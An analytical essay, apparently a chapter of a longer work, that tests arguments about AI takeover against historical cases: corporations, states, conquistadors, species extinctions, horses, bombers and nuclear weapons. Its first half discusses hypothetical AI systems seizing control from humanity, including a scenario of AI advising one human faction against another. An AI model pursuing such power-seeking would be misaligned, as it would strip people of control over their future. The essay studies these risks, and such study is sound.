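In the general arguments, AI is one more powerful technology, but in the agent arguments it is a rival. Testing the agent arguments therefore requires past cases in which something capable pursued its own ends while people or other creatures stood in its way. Few machines fit that description, so writers on both sides have used companies, governments, children, invading armies and our own species instead.

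Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, reduces the usual agent argument to three claims before criticizing it. The first is that if people build AI systems more capable than the most capable human, any given system will probably be goal-directed, meaning roughly that it steers towards some outcome. The second is that the outcomes these systems steer towards will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. The third is that the systems could take control of the future from humans, either suddenly or by slowly gathering wealth and power. Much of the support for the second claim comes from the idea that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a system that pursued one without limit would seek any resources humans were using.

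To run this on the past we need two blanks, because the party in danger is not always humanity:

1. X pursues goals.
2. X's goals, fully pursued, would leave Y with almost nothing that Y values.
3. X is competent enough to take control from Y.

Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, made a takeover argument about Victorian machinery. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch dated June 13, 1863, and signed "Cellarius", he observed that machines had advanced quickly, from the lever to the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern*, while animals and plants changed slowly. People were also giving machines more and more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which he thought would one day serve them as intellect has served us. He predicted that humans would become the inferior race over the ages.

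Butler expected machines to keep humans in comfortable captivity. Man would be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and the machines would treat us kindly because they would need us to feed them, repair them and build new ones. He still called for the immediate destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, our servitude had already begun. It is hard to say how seriously he meant this. When he reworked the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), some reviewers took it for a satire on Darwin, which he denied.

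The machines of 1863 fail the core argument's first premise. The self-acting power that Butler could see was something like a steam engine's governor, a pair of spinning weights that close a valve when the engine runs too fast. A governor has a goal only in the sense that a thermostat does, and Grace puts the thermostat at the bottom of a scale whose upper end is a system that would buy up research and build a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees. Butler rejected the second premise because he thought machines would be free of ambition and avarice, and that their interests and ours were inseparable. The third premise also fails, since engines were stronger than people but could not plan anything. So the core argument, unlike most of the general arguments, does not imply that steam engines were dangerous.

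Butler relied instead on a trend. He argued that machines improve faster than we do and must eventually overtake us. The trend was real, but he gave no date, so nobody can score his prediction as false. If AI does take over, he will have been right about the successors of the machines he knew.

### Corporations in place of AI

Comparisons between AI and big business are older than Grace's essay. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in BuzzFeed that the superintelligence feared in Silicon Valley, which pursues one aim at the expense of everything else, is really a description of unchecked capitalism. Scott Alexander replied on Slate Star Codex in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that the two are alike in many ways. Facebook's employees, for example, know that people value friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act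 on it. But he denied that the resemblance made the fear of AI absurd. A fusion power plant would resemble a star in many ways, and nobody concludes from this that fusion power will never exist. Chiang also thought runaway capitalism was a real danger, so the resemblance, if it shows anything, is a reason to worry about both.

An analogy tests an argument only when someone applies the argument's premises to the other case and checks whether they hold. Grace did this by rewriting the argument with "corporation" in place of "AI". A few lines about machine learning no longer made sense, but she judged that the argument didn't depend on them.

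The first premise applies easily to corporations. A company that pursues revenue persistently will tend to outlast one that doesn't, so competition favours goal-directed companies just as it is supposed to favour goal-directed AI. For the second premise, Grace hardly had to change the example. In the original argument, an AI told only to maximize a company's revenue might be profitable for a while and then gather enough influence to do society blatant harm, and so might the company itself. Nobody knows how to write all of human welfare into a corporate charter either. As for the third premise, corporations have been superhuman for centuries, if "superhuman" means more capable than the most capable human. A large corporation can design an airliner, which no individual could do in a lifetime.

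All three premises hold for corporations, so the argument implies that they are an existential threat, which is too strong a conclusion. Grace concludes that the argument "does point at real issues with corporations", but that we don't generally think these issues could kill everyone. Corporate goals overlap with ours enough that many people are glad corporations exist, and other organized groups mostly keep them in check.

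The argument does a little better when we test it on a particular company in a particular place and time. In 1600 Queen Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company to trade for profit. By 1803 it ruled much of India and had an army of about 260,000 men, roughly twice the size of Britain's. It had kept collecting land tax in Bengal through the famine of 1769–70, which by most estimates killed millions. Parliament ended its rule only in 1858. Someone who warned in 1600 that the people of Bengal would lose control to a company would have been right, though the same warning about humanity as a whole would have been false.

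Defenders of the AI argument can reply that corporations consist of humans, who can rein them in, or that corporations aren't smart enough to win or coherent enough to pursue one goal to the end. Grace doesn't dispute that these differences may be what saves us from corporations, but she asks that the argument mention them, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations. Each difference gives a new argument, and the defender has to choose one and test it.

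Two researchers who defended the basic case pointed to the difference in competence between corporations and AI systems. They replied that a corporation has no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity, because it contains a small fraction of the world's people, who share its aims only in part and coordinate badly. They would also rewrite the third premise, because they think the argument depends on whether developers will keep building more capable systems until one could overpower everyone, and depends little on what the first slightly superhuman system could do.

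With that wording, the argument no longer implies that corporations are dangerous, but it makes a much more demanding claim about AI, since an AI could be cleverer than any one person without being stronger than all people together. Grace compares a genius in the Stone Age, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an ordinary American today, who can get drinks from overseas because of what other people have discovered and built. She adds that the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. The defenders can accept all of this, but their argument now depends on how far AI will go beyond the human level, and the history of corporations has no bearing on that.

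The other obvious difference, that corporations consist of humans, is less solid once we ask how it protects us. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people steer the economy both deliberately, through strikes, boycotts and choices about what to buy, and without trying, because the economy can't run without them. Wages have made up about 60 percent of American national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. A company in such an economy has to please workers and customers to survive, regardless of its charter.

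AI could remove this protection. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if machines do the work, companies will no longer depend on employees, and households will lose the wages that gave them influence as customers. Firms that kept people in charge would lose ground to firms that didn't. The harmless record of corporations in Grace's test would then be weak evidence about future corporations, which would lack the dependence on people that made earlier ones manageable. This is a good reply, but it relies on the forecast that AI will take over nearly all paid work instead of creating new jobs as earlier machines did.

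### Why states are the harder case

Corporations are a convenient choice for a sceptic because governments have always had power over them. One response to Grace points out that the governments of the United States and China are far larger than any company, and argues that if the most powerful AI systems pose the greatest risk, we should also look at the most powerful human organizations. Companies may have behaved tolerably partly because governments would never let them keep nuclear weapons, and perhaps some would have kept them if they could.

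In 1900, states pursued territory and security, often at the expense of the people in their way, and could raise armies of millions and tax whole continents. The first and third premises held at least as well as they do for corporations, and the second held for some states and some populations. Between 1900 and 1962, governments in Germany, the Soviet Union and China caused tens of millions of deaths through mass murder and famine, and two world wars killed tens of millions more. Someone who warned in 1900 that states would cause human extinction would have been wrong about extinction but right to expect catastrophes on a vast scale.

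The response to Grace concludes only that it is unclear whether the record of governments supports the AI argument or undermines it. No government has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever, but the writer finds it conceivable that technology could change both facts. Kulveit and colleagues explain why oppressive governments have fallen or softened. Even the worst regimes of the past needed people to farm, fight and keep records, so their subjects kept some influence over them, and a regime that could not meet basic needs eventually collapsed. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. They see a partial precedent in rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their people's work.

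So the AI argument may still prove too much when applied to states, but the objection can't rest only on its implication that very powerful organizations with their own aims are dangerous. After the twentieth century, it is hard to call that implication wrong.

### Descendants with other values

In 2012, the economist Robin Hanson commented on *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. They had warned that machines might surpass us in science, charisma and strategy, leaving us nothing to bargain with, and might incidentally destroy what we value. Hanson quoted the passage with "descendants" in place of the words for machines, and it read almost as well. He argued that Muehlhauser and Salamon were worried about being overtaken by successors with more power and different values, a worry that hardly depends on whether those successors are machines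 or biological.

He developed the point in 2023 on his blog, Overcoming Bias, from three assumptions: that human cultures can vary enormously, that over the past 100,000 years they have changed at a pace that roughly tracks technology and the economy, and that this pace will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If all three are right, our descendants will soon have values that we would find alien, with or without AI, and some of us will live to see them take charge.

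Nearly every modern generation has satisfied these premises in relation to its parents. The young pursue their own goals, disagree with the old about religion, sex and authority, and end up with all the power. If the test is whether extinction followed, the argument gives a false alarm every time, because the young don't exterminate the old. One reader of Hanson's comment objected that descendants have rarely had both the power and the wish to wipe out their ancestors. The reader added that generations disagree about which god to worship, not about whether to turn the Earth and its inhabitants into computing hardware. Another reply was that we could also call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our "child", but nobody would treat it like one.

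If we instead test whether each generation lost control of the future, the warning is correct every time, because people have no say in what happens after they die. Yet few people regard the passing of the Victorians as a catastrophe. This makes Hanson's argument awkward for anyone who describes the danger of AI as "humanity losing control of its future". No generation chose the rise of farming, cities or industry, so it isn't clear how much control people had to lose.

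Hanson names three ways a sudden AI takeover would differ from ordinary succession: the successors would be machines, the change would be much faster, and a single victorious AI would be less likely to respect the property of obsolete humans. He doubts that the first matters and finds the second implausible. The third deserves more weight than he gives it. Being overtaken is bearable for old people today in large part because the young could vote to confiscate the pensions and savings they live on, but mostly don't.

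In the most careful reply to Hanson, Carlsmith divides Hanson's argument into two claims, that AI systems will be more like us than people fear and that future humans will be less like us than people hope. He finds the first under-argued, because training an AI to fit into a human workplace may not give it human values, and laws that protect people may not bind AI systems that hold most of the hard power.

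Carlsmith grants the second point for the sake of argument, supposing that human values would drift until our descendants built a world that was worthless to us, even after we had understood it fully. He points out that this would be a reason to worry about human descendants as well, and gives no reason to relax about AI. It also concerns only how good the future would be. Whether our successors kill us is a separate question, and the ordinary human generations in Hanson's comparison did not kill their predecessors.

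Hanson's readers may feel that we ought to be glad the ancient Greeks failed to fix our values in advance. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, because almost any creature is glad to exist with the values it has. Beings who loved suffering would be glad that we had not prevented them. He asks instead whether the Greeks would be glad if they could think it over with all the facts. Aristotle defended slavery. If he could have been argued out of it, then abolition was a gain by his own standards, and he would have been mistaken to prevent it. Hanson, however, holds that reasoning had little to do with how values changed. If so, the Greeks might be horrified by us however long they reflected, and it is hard to see why their example should reassure anyone.

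Carlsmith still has some sympathy for Hanson. He is uncomfortable with the idea of controlling what future people value, and thinks people who work on controlling AI's values should be too. But the tester can use his question as a standard. Losing control counts as a disaster for Y if Y, fully informed, would judge it to be one.

A critic of proposals to pause AI has argued that agriculture would have looked like an existential risk to a band of hunter-gatherers, and that in an important sense the band would have been right. War, slavery and displacement destroyed whole cultures of foragers. The world went on without them because it was larger than any band, and the critic suggests that it is also larger than the human species. If AI systems turn out to be people of a kind, most of what is valuable in the future may happen among them. The critic expects them to live peacefully alongside us,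 and grants that it would be a terrible tragedy if they did not.

One reply was that the first farmers planted crops to feed their own children, and might have stopped if they had known they were preparing their own replacement. Another was that most foragers never chose to farm, but kept hunting until farmers outnumbered them and then drove them out or killed them. Ancient DNA supports this for much of Europe, where farmers of Anatolian origin largely replaced the foragers, with some intermarriage.

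By Carlsmith's standard, the foragers who died out would hardly have approved on reflection. The critic reaches a more favorable verdict by taking the point of view of the farmers' descendants, who include nearly everyone alive. These descendants share the foragers' human capacity for grief and friendship, so a forager could have recognized much of what we care about. There is no guarantee of this much continuity between us and AI systems, since their values need not come from human biology. The case therefore weakens the claim that displacement by AI would necessarily end everything valuable, but it is also one of history's clearer examples of people losing everything to a more capable rival.

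### Cases in which the less capable side lost

The best-known of the other examples that defenders of the agent argument cite involve our own species. Mammoths and giant ground sloths disappeared after people reached their ranges, and many researchers blame hunting at least in part, along with a changing climate. The hunters wanted meat and had no hostility toward the animals, which bred too slowly to replace those killed. This case matches the warning that a powerful agent can destroy things incidentally while pursuing its goals.

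In 2023 a forecaster collected reference classes for AI risk, meaning sets of past cases that it might be compared to. One class was the arrival of unusually capable species. The share of existing species driven to extinction ranged from 0 to 67 percent, depending on which animals and which newcomers were counted. The highest figures come from the large animals that vanished after humans arrived. Others come from mammals that people introduced to islands, which wiped out native birds, and from estimates adjusted for how exceptional humans are.

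The forecaster set the weights by intuition, and the weighted average was 6.69 percent. A geometric mean, which gives small values more influence, was 0.524 percent. The same material therefore supports a figure of roughly one in fifteen or one in two hundred, depending on the averaging method. Both figures are well above zero and well below the near-certainty that some people attach to the argument.

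Neanderthals seem a closer match, since they competed with *Homo sapiens* for the same resources and were not prey. But the evidence that *Homo sapiens* killed them off is mixed. Climate change may have caused much of their decline, and they also interbred with the newcomers, so most people outside Africa carry a little Neanderthal DNA. When a reader proposed earlier humans as a separate reference class, the forecaster estimated that our species might have caused the extinction of one of about 18 others in the genus *Homo*, or 5.6 percent, which is close to the figure for species in general.

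Grace objects more bluntly to the use of species, pointing out that elephants are much cleverer than gnats and have not conquered them. Species of every level of intelligence live side by side. Among people, too, the cleverest rarely rule the rest, and money, allies and a trustworthy reputation often matter more than intelligence. The mammoth example shows what happened when humans wanted something that mammoths had, but most pairs of species of unequal intelligence have no such conflict.

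Conquest is a better source of cases where both sides could think and plan. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and two years later controlled the capital of an empire of several million. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, took the emperor hostage, and ruled through him. Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and sometimes against enemies with more cannon.

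Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally take over a large part of the world with technology and cunning that are better, but not vastly better, than its opponents'. Steel, horses and guns gave the Spanish conquistadors an edge but didn't make them invincible. They also needed to exploit local rivalries, and in the final assault on the Aztec capital their native allies outnumbered them by at least 80 to one. He thinks AI might win in a similar way, by advising one human faction against another. The conquistadors succeeded even though they fought among themselves, which is a problem for the reassuring argument that AI systems, like clever humans, would have no reason to unite against everyone else.

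The main dispute is about disease. Smallpox swept through Mexico during the war, and an epidemic and a civil war had weakened the Incas before Pizarro came. Kokotajlo first conceded that his lesson might hold only in times of chaos, then withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. Afonso's campaign involved neither plague nor civil war, though he sought ports, not whole empires. Change in the defenders' strength also matters. A modern soldier could do far more damage to the Inca army than one of Pizarro's men, but no soldier today can seize even a small city alone, because everyone else has modern weapons too.

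Judged on what people knew in 1519, the argument would probably have raised no alarm about the Spaniards and so missed the danger. The Aztec court could see that they had goals, including getting a great deal of Aztec gold. But the third premise would have seemed absurd, because a court with tens of thousands of warriors had no reason to think that 500 men could take the empire. This result helps the argument's defenders in one respect, since it suggests that people underestimate how small an advantage can be enough. It also means that defenders can't use the conquest as an example of the argument predicting correctly.

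In the last case, which involves no enemy, Matthew Lowenstein, a historian at the Hoover Institution, uses the horse as a stand-in for humanity. Humans and horses worked together for nearly 6,000 years, and for most of that time each advance in technology increased the demand for horses. In the nineteenth century people predicted that canals, railways and bicycles would make horses obsolete, but for decades they were wrong. Trains replaced horses over long distances but brought so many more goods and passengers to the stations that short journeys needed more horses. Then lorries and tractors, helped by good roads, took over the remaining work. The number of horses, ponies and donkeys in the United States peaked above 25 million in 1920 and fell to about 3 million by 1970.

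Lowenstein uses this against a hopeful argument based on comparative advantage, the economic theory that two parties can gain from trade even when one is worse at everything. The theory doesn't guarantee that the weaker party will earn enough to live on. Suppose a horse eats a crop that would sell for $100 a year, while a tractor can do the horse's work for $60. A farmer who keeps the horse loses $40 a year and will sell it unless its company is worth that much to them. Lowenstein notes that people were fond of horses, but not enough to set aside huge areas of land for their feed.

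The horses had no say in whether tractors replaced them. Humans start with more control over AI because they own land, can vote and design the AI systems. These advantages may not be enough if, as Kulveit and colleagues suggest, people could own most of the economy on paper and still lose their influence over what it does.

### Extinction or loss of control, and for whom

The verdict on the agent argument depends on which column of the table below one reads. The foragers, large animals and horses could not have assessed any premises, so those entries describe how the premises look to us.

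| X and Y | Do the premises hold? | Did Y die out? | Did Y lose control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines and humanity, 1863 | No | No | No |
| Corporations and humanity, 1600 | Yes, on the wording Grace tested | No | No, but the people of Bengal did |
| States and humanity, 1900 | Yes, for some states | No | Not as a whole, but whole populations did |
| Each generation and its parents | Yes, on Hanson's reading | No | Yes |
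| Farmers and foragers | Yes | Many groups did | Yes, almost everywhere |
| Spaniards and Aztecs, 1519 | The third seemed not to | No | Yes |
| Humans and large animals | Yes | Many species did | They had little to lose |
| Humans and horses, around 1900 | Yes, if indifference is enough for the second | No, but American numbers fell by almost nine tenths | Yes, thousands of years earlier |

If a sceptic counts only extinction, the arguments mostly gave false alarms, with exceptions among the foragers and the mammoths. Most of their predictions were right if a defender counts loss of control, which the last column records. Bostrom's definition of existential risk allows this, because it includes a permanent and drastic loss of prospects. But the column also includes every generation of parents, who lost control to their children, and that loss was neither a surprise nor, to most of them, a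 tragedy. The defender therefore has to explain what makes some losses of control drastic and others ordinary. Carlsmith does this by asking how those who lose control would see it.

The choice of Y matters as much. Humanity survived every event in the table, and sceptics are right that no corporation, state or conquistador threatened the whole species before nuclear weapons. But the agent argument puts all of humanity in the position of the Aztecs, with no larger human world to carry on afterwards, so the relevant outcome is what happened to the weaker side. A defender who scores the cases this way must also count the weaker sides that held out. Japan, Siam and Ethiopia all stayed independent through the nineteenth century despite facing better-armed empires.

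As it stands, the argument does little to distinguish among powerful agents, because it implies that nearly all of them are dangerous. The cases above suggest adding a premise that might help, which is that X does not need Y. Corporations and states have needed people, and people have survived them. Farmers did not need foragers, and after 1920 American farmers needed fewer horses every year. The premise is less helpful for predicting loss of control. The Spaniards badly needed native workers, and that need kept native people alive as a population, but the Spaniards still took away their freedom and forced them into the silver mines of Potosí.

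Even where the new premise fits, it fits the cases that suggested it, so it would have to be tested on others. The idea is also an old one. Butler thought the machines would look after us because they could not reproduce without our help, though he added that this might not last.

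## Bombers and nuclear weapons

In the twentieth century, well-informed people in responsible jobs predicted the end of civilisation, first from bomber aircraft and then from nuclear weapons. Most of the fears about railways, telegraphs and coffee that sceptics collect were not about the end of civilisation. Sceptics can't attribute the bomber and nuclear warnings to ignorance, and these warnings also show defenders of the AI arguments that serious people have been wrong about the end of the world before.

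### The bomber in 1932

The most famous prediction about bombers comes from *A Fear for the Future*, a speech Stanley Baldwin gave to the House of Commons on November 10, 1932. Baldwin had already been prime minister twice and had chaired the Committee of Imperial Defence for five years.

He thought that "the bomber will always get through" because defenders would have too much space to search. Bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, so the defenders of a large town would have to look for a few aircraft in sectors of up to hundreds of cubic miles, often full of cloud. He said that no expert in Europe believed they could do it. In his view, the only defence left was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed yours.

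Baldwin then explained why he expected every remedy to fail. If governments limited the size of aircraft, scientists would work on smaller and stronger bombs. If they banned bombing, a country facing defeat would bomb anyway, as Britain had used gas soon after its enemies did in the First World War. If they abolished air forces, airliners could still carry bombs. He hoped the young might one day refuse to use the weapon. Otherwise, European civilisation would be "wiped out" in the next war, and by no force more than air power.

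Others in Parliament agreed. Clement Attlee, a future prime minister, said in the same debate that civilisation would not survive without restraints on air warfare, as quoted in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a Palladium essay sceptical of technological doom. The following March, according to the newspaper report *Discussion in the House of Commons*, Winston Churchill accepted that air power might end either war or civilisation, but complained that Baldwin had caused alarm without offering guidance.

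Baldwin's reasoning adds to the argument from competition the premise that no defence exists. It is also more specific than the general arguments about steam or electricity, because a listener can test it by measuring how many bombers get through and how many people each ton of bombs kills.

Airminded's *Repost*, by a historian of air war, lists British government assumptions from about 1938. Officials expected the German air force to drop 3,500 tons of bombs on London on the first day and 700 tons a day after that, in a war lasting 60 days. They assumed each ton would kill 24 people and seriously wound another 24. That adds up to about 45,000 tons of bombs and more than a million dead.

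The actual number was far smaller. Hansard's *Enemy Bombing Raids* records that the home secretary, Herbert Morrison, put the civilian dead at 57,468 from the outbreak of war to the end of September 1944. Bombing had also destroyed 190,000 homes and damaged 4 million. Yet Germany dropped roughly 71,000 tons on Britain during the war, more than the officials' assumptions imply. Their biggest mistake was overestimating how many people a ton of bombs would kill, which was fewer than one on average. The slower pace of the bombing also gave people time to leave the cities, take shelter and repair the damage.

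Baldwin was partly right about defence. Radar, which British engineers first demonstrated in 1935, solved his search problem by day because fighter pilots now knew where to look. But most of the bombers that came at night in the winter of 1940–41 still got through. He was right that cities would burn and that agreements would not protect civilians from bombs. Allied raids killed several hundred thousand people in Germany, and American bombers killed about 100,000 in Tokyo in a single night. He was too pessimistic about gas. The European powers had stocks of it but never dropped it on each other's cities, probably because each expected the others to retaliate with gas.

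He was wrong about civilisation. Palladium puts the war's toll at around 7 percent of Europe's population, about the same share as died in the Thirty Years' War, which armies fought with pikes and muskets. It adds that new weapons such as tanks and aircraft probably caused less than a tenth of the deaths.

The alarm was false. Competition did push every side into bombing cities, as Baldwin predicted, but he had no good reason to think that bombing on that scale would destroy a society. The AI argument from competition likewise gives no good reason to think that a harmful race would lead to an existential catastrophe.

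Baldwin's argument had become stronger by the end of the war. He had called the possibilities of air warfare "incalculable", and in August 1945 one aircraft destroyed most of Hiroshima with one bomb. By the 1960s, missiles that nobody could reliably stop carried warheads far more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. His claim that there was no defence was by then nearly true, and the weapons were powerful enough to support his conclusion. Someone who tests his argument against the war he was predicting will record a false alarm, but the same argument would have been much stronger if made about the next world war.

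The warning also did harm, which weakens the case for excusing false alarms as harmless. Many historians think that the fear of a knock-out blow from the air made British ministers more willing to give in to Hitler over Czechoslovakia in 1938. The same fear was also one reason Britain funded radar, shelters and the evacuation of children.

### Setting fire to the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, physicists planning the atomic bomb considered whether it might ignite the air. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, who directed much of the early work, as saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

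The worry was based on a specific mechanism. At very high temperatures, light atomic nuclei collide hard enough to fuse, which releases energy. If a bomb's explosion made nitrogen in the air fuse, and that fusion heated the surrounding air enough for its nitrogen to fuse too, the reaction could spread around the planet.

Several physicists soon found persuasive reasons why this could not happen. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote them up in August 1946 as Los Alamos report LA-602. The historian Alex Wellerstein says on his blog, Restricted Data, that their logic before the first bomb test, Trinity, in July 1945 was probably similar, though it is not clear whether it was exactly the same.

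The report compares the energy that fusing nitrogen would add to a region of hot air with the energy the region would lose. The main loss is radiation from hot electrons. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes without heating anything nearby. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger. They assumed that nuclei would react about as often as their size allowed and that every reaction would release a large amount of energy.

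Even on these assumptions, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at extremely high temperatures, where losses were about 1.6 times the gains. To heat enough air to those temperatures, a bomb would have had to burn more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium with perfect efficiency. A fireball that size would also lose energy as its electrons passed it to the light travelling through the fireball.

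The report ends less confidently than it begins. It concludes that it is "unreasonable to expect" the reaction to spread, but it leaves open a distant possibility that a more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself, and it recommends further work because the experimental basis was thin. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, raised a similar worry in 1946 about exploding a bomb under water. He admitted that nuclear physics was not his subject, and Wellerstein thinks he was more afraid of a public backlash against careless scientists than of the end of the world.

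In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, showed that no explosion could start a spreading nuclear reaction in the Earth's air or oceans. They calculated that such a reaction in the oceans would require 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the oceans contain, and a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons.

The alarm of 1942 was therefore false, but the physicists had an unusually good way of finding out. Their argument predicted danger only as long as nobody knew whether the reaction would gain more energy than it lost, and they could calculate that before anyone tested a bomb. The calculation is also better evidence than the world's survival of Trinity, because if the air had caught fire, nobody would have been left to record that the prediction was correct.

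In October 1945 Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi about the planned hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super". He saw no chance that it would ignite the atmosphere, and wrote that its danger "does not lie in physical nature but in human behavior".

That difference explains why nobody has settled the risk of nuclear war as LA-602 nearly settled the risk that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Nitrogen reacts the same way whatever anyone believes about it, so a correct answer stays correct. Leaders have to avoid war again every year, and they can change their conduct after hearing a forecast. The physicists could also assume the worst about nitrogen and still find a margin of safety, but that method doesn't work for leaders, because the worst assumption is that they will start a war. Anyone estimating the risk has to judge how leaders will probably behave, and experts have disagreed about that since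 1945.

### Forecasts of war and of many nuclear states

The political scientist John Mueller has collected failed forecasts about nuclear weapons. His *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*, published by the Cato Institute, quotes the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow, who in 1960 called it a "certainty" that several nuclear weapons would go off within ten years. *Atomic Obsession* (Mueller, 2010) adds a CIA director who thought nuclear war would become "almost inevitable" once China had the bomb, which it tested in 1964.

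The best-known forecast about the spread of nuclear weapons is from Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*. When a reporter asked on March 21 whether he still had any hope of a nuclear test ban treaty, Kennedy replied that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25.

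| Forecast | Condition attached | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bertrand Russell, 1951: by 2000, the end of human life, a return to barbarism or a single world government | Unless something quite unforeseeable occurred | None of the three |
| Kennedy as a candidate, 1960: perhaps 10, 15 or 20 nuclear states by 1964 | None in the passage Mueller quotes | Five |
| Snow, 1960: some bombs going off within ten years | If there was no agreement to stop testing and the arms race went on | No nuclear explosions except tests |
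| Kennedy as president, 1963: perhaps 10 nuclear states by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 | "Unless we are successful" in the test-ban talks | Five declared, and probably Israel, by 1970; India tested a device in 1974 |
| Hans Morgenthau, political scientist, 1979: the world moving unavoidably towards strategic nuclear war | None; he said nobody could prevent it | No nuclear war |

Kennedy feared that there might be ten nuclear-armed states by 1970. More than half a century later there are nine, according to SIPRI (2026), a research institute in Stockholm that tracks the world's arsenals. Those nine states held an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026.

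These forecasts were conditional, which changes how we should score them. Snow was urging scientists to support an agreement on tests, and he described what would follow without one. Kennedy was explaining why he kept negotiating. Less than five months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground. Counting Kennedy's forecast as simply wrong would ignore its condition. But we can't simply count it as right either, because the treaty only partly met that condition. Underground tests continued, and France and China refused to sign.

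Mueller's list also leaves out forecasts that underestimated how soon a country would get the bomb. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* reports that American guesses in 1945 about when the Soviet Union would have a bomb ranged from two years to 20 years to never. The Soviets tested one in August 1949, and nearly everyone was shocked. Forecasters expected a determined rival to take longer than it did, even though they expected everyone else to get the bomb too soon, so the record doesn't show that they always exaggerated.

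### The general arguments in 1945

A tester can also ignore the historical forecasters and apply today's general arguments to the atomic bomb as it looked in late 1945. The arguments from competition and from catastrophic tools are the most relevant.

The argument from competition depends on the bomb making rivalry fiercer, which was easy to foresee. The United States had just used two bombs, and the Soviet Union had strong reasons to want its own. In 1946 the American government proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work, but the Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports one explanation from an earlier study, that the Soviets saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. In the race that followed, the world's arsenals grew to about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s.

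Someone who had only this argument would have worried about the bomb and correctly predicted an arms race that neither side wanted. But they would also have worried about steam, electricity and computers, and been as worried about cotton mills as about the bomb. The bomb was more frightening because of specific knowledge about how many people it could kill.

The argument from catastrophic tools depends on what else a technology helps people build. The atomic bomb of 1945 helped people build the hydrogen bomb, which needs a fission explosion to set it off. Teller and Fermi were already writing to each other about the hydrogen bomb, and they would have found clear cause for alarm if they had applied the version of the argument about faster invention. Most newspaper readers had never heard of a hydrogen bomb, so anyone running the test has to decide whose knowledge counts.

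The version of the argument about wider access would have given no reason for alarm, because only a huge government project had managed to build the first bombs, and the right kinds of uranium and plutonium were extremely scarce. That conclusion has been correct so far, since no private group has ever built a nuclear weapon. Mueller explains why it would still be hard for a terrorist group, which would have to obtain closely guarded material, set up a sophisticated workshop, trust criminals and foreign collaborators, and move an untested device into place unnoticed.

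Unlike the argument from competition, the argument from catastrophic tools distinguishes the bomb from steam and electricity. This is some evidence that it can distinguish dangerous technologies from others, but the evidence comes from very few cases, and the first version of the argument also implied that the computers of 1950 were dangerous.

### Easy nukes

In a 2019 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. He imagined that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to release atomic energy with household materials, for instance by sending an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Any angry person could then have destroyed a city, and governments would have had to choose between constant massacres and very close surveillance of everyone.

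In reality, a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only large and expensive plants can produce. Nobody knew this when Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933. If Bostrom is right, part of our safety comes from a fact about nature that nobody could have counted on.

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) defines a "recipe for ruin" as a simple, cheap set of instructions that an ordinary person or small group could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. He says nobody knows of one today, but he expects people to discover one eventually if science continues under its present institutions. He doesn't argue for this in detail, and he suggests that physicists and chemists find it more plausible than economists do because they have a better sense of how much about the physical world might still be undiscovered.

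The result may not have been pure luck. If common materials could explode like atomic bombs after simple treatment, lightning, volcanoes or a blacksmith might have set them off long ago. The secret official history of the bomb project made a similar argument about igniting the air, based on the general stability of matter in the universe. But, as with the chain reaction, engineers might have managed what nature never did, so this makes easy nukes less likely without ruling them out.

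The thought experiment describes an imaginary world, so a tester can't count it as a hit. It does identify the premise our safety depended on, that few people had access. It also shows how good reasoning can produce a false alarm. Someone in 1933 who feared that Szilard's idea would let anyone build an atomic bomb at home would have been wrong, but nothing known at the time ruled that out.

### False alarm or managed danger

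About 40 years after Hiroshima, the Federation of American Scientists, founded by atomic scientists in 1945, offered three explanations for why there had been no nuclear war. The world might have been extraordinarily lucky, the risk might never have been as high as people feared, or the public reaction to the danger might have reduced it. The federation thought all three were probably true. It also noted that people in 1960 had feared there would be 50 to 70 nuclear powers, but there turned out to be five to seven.

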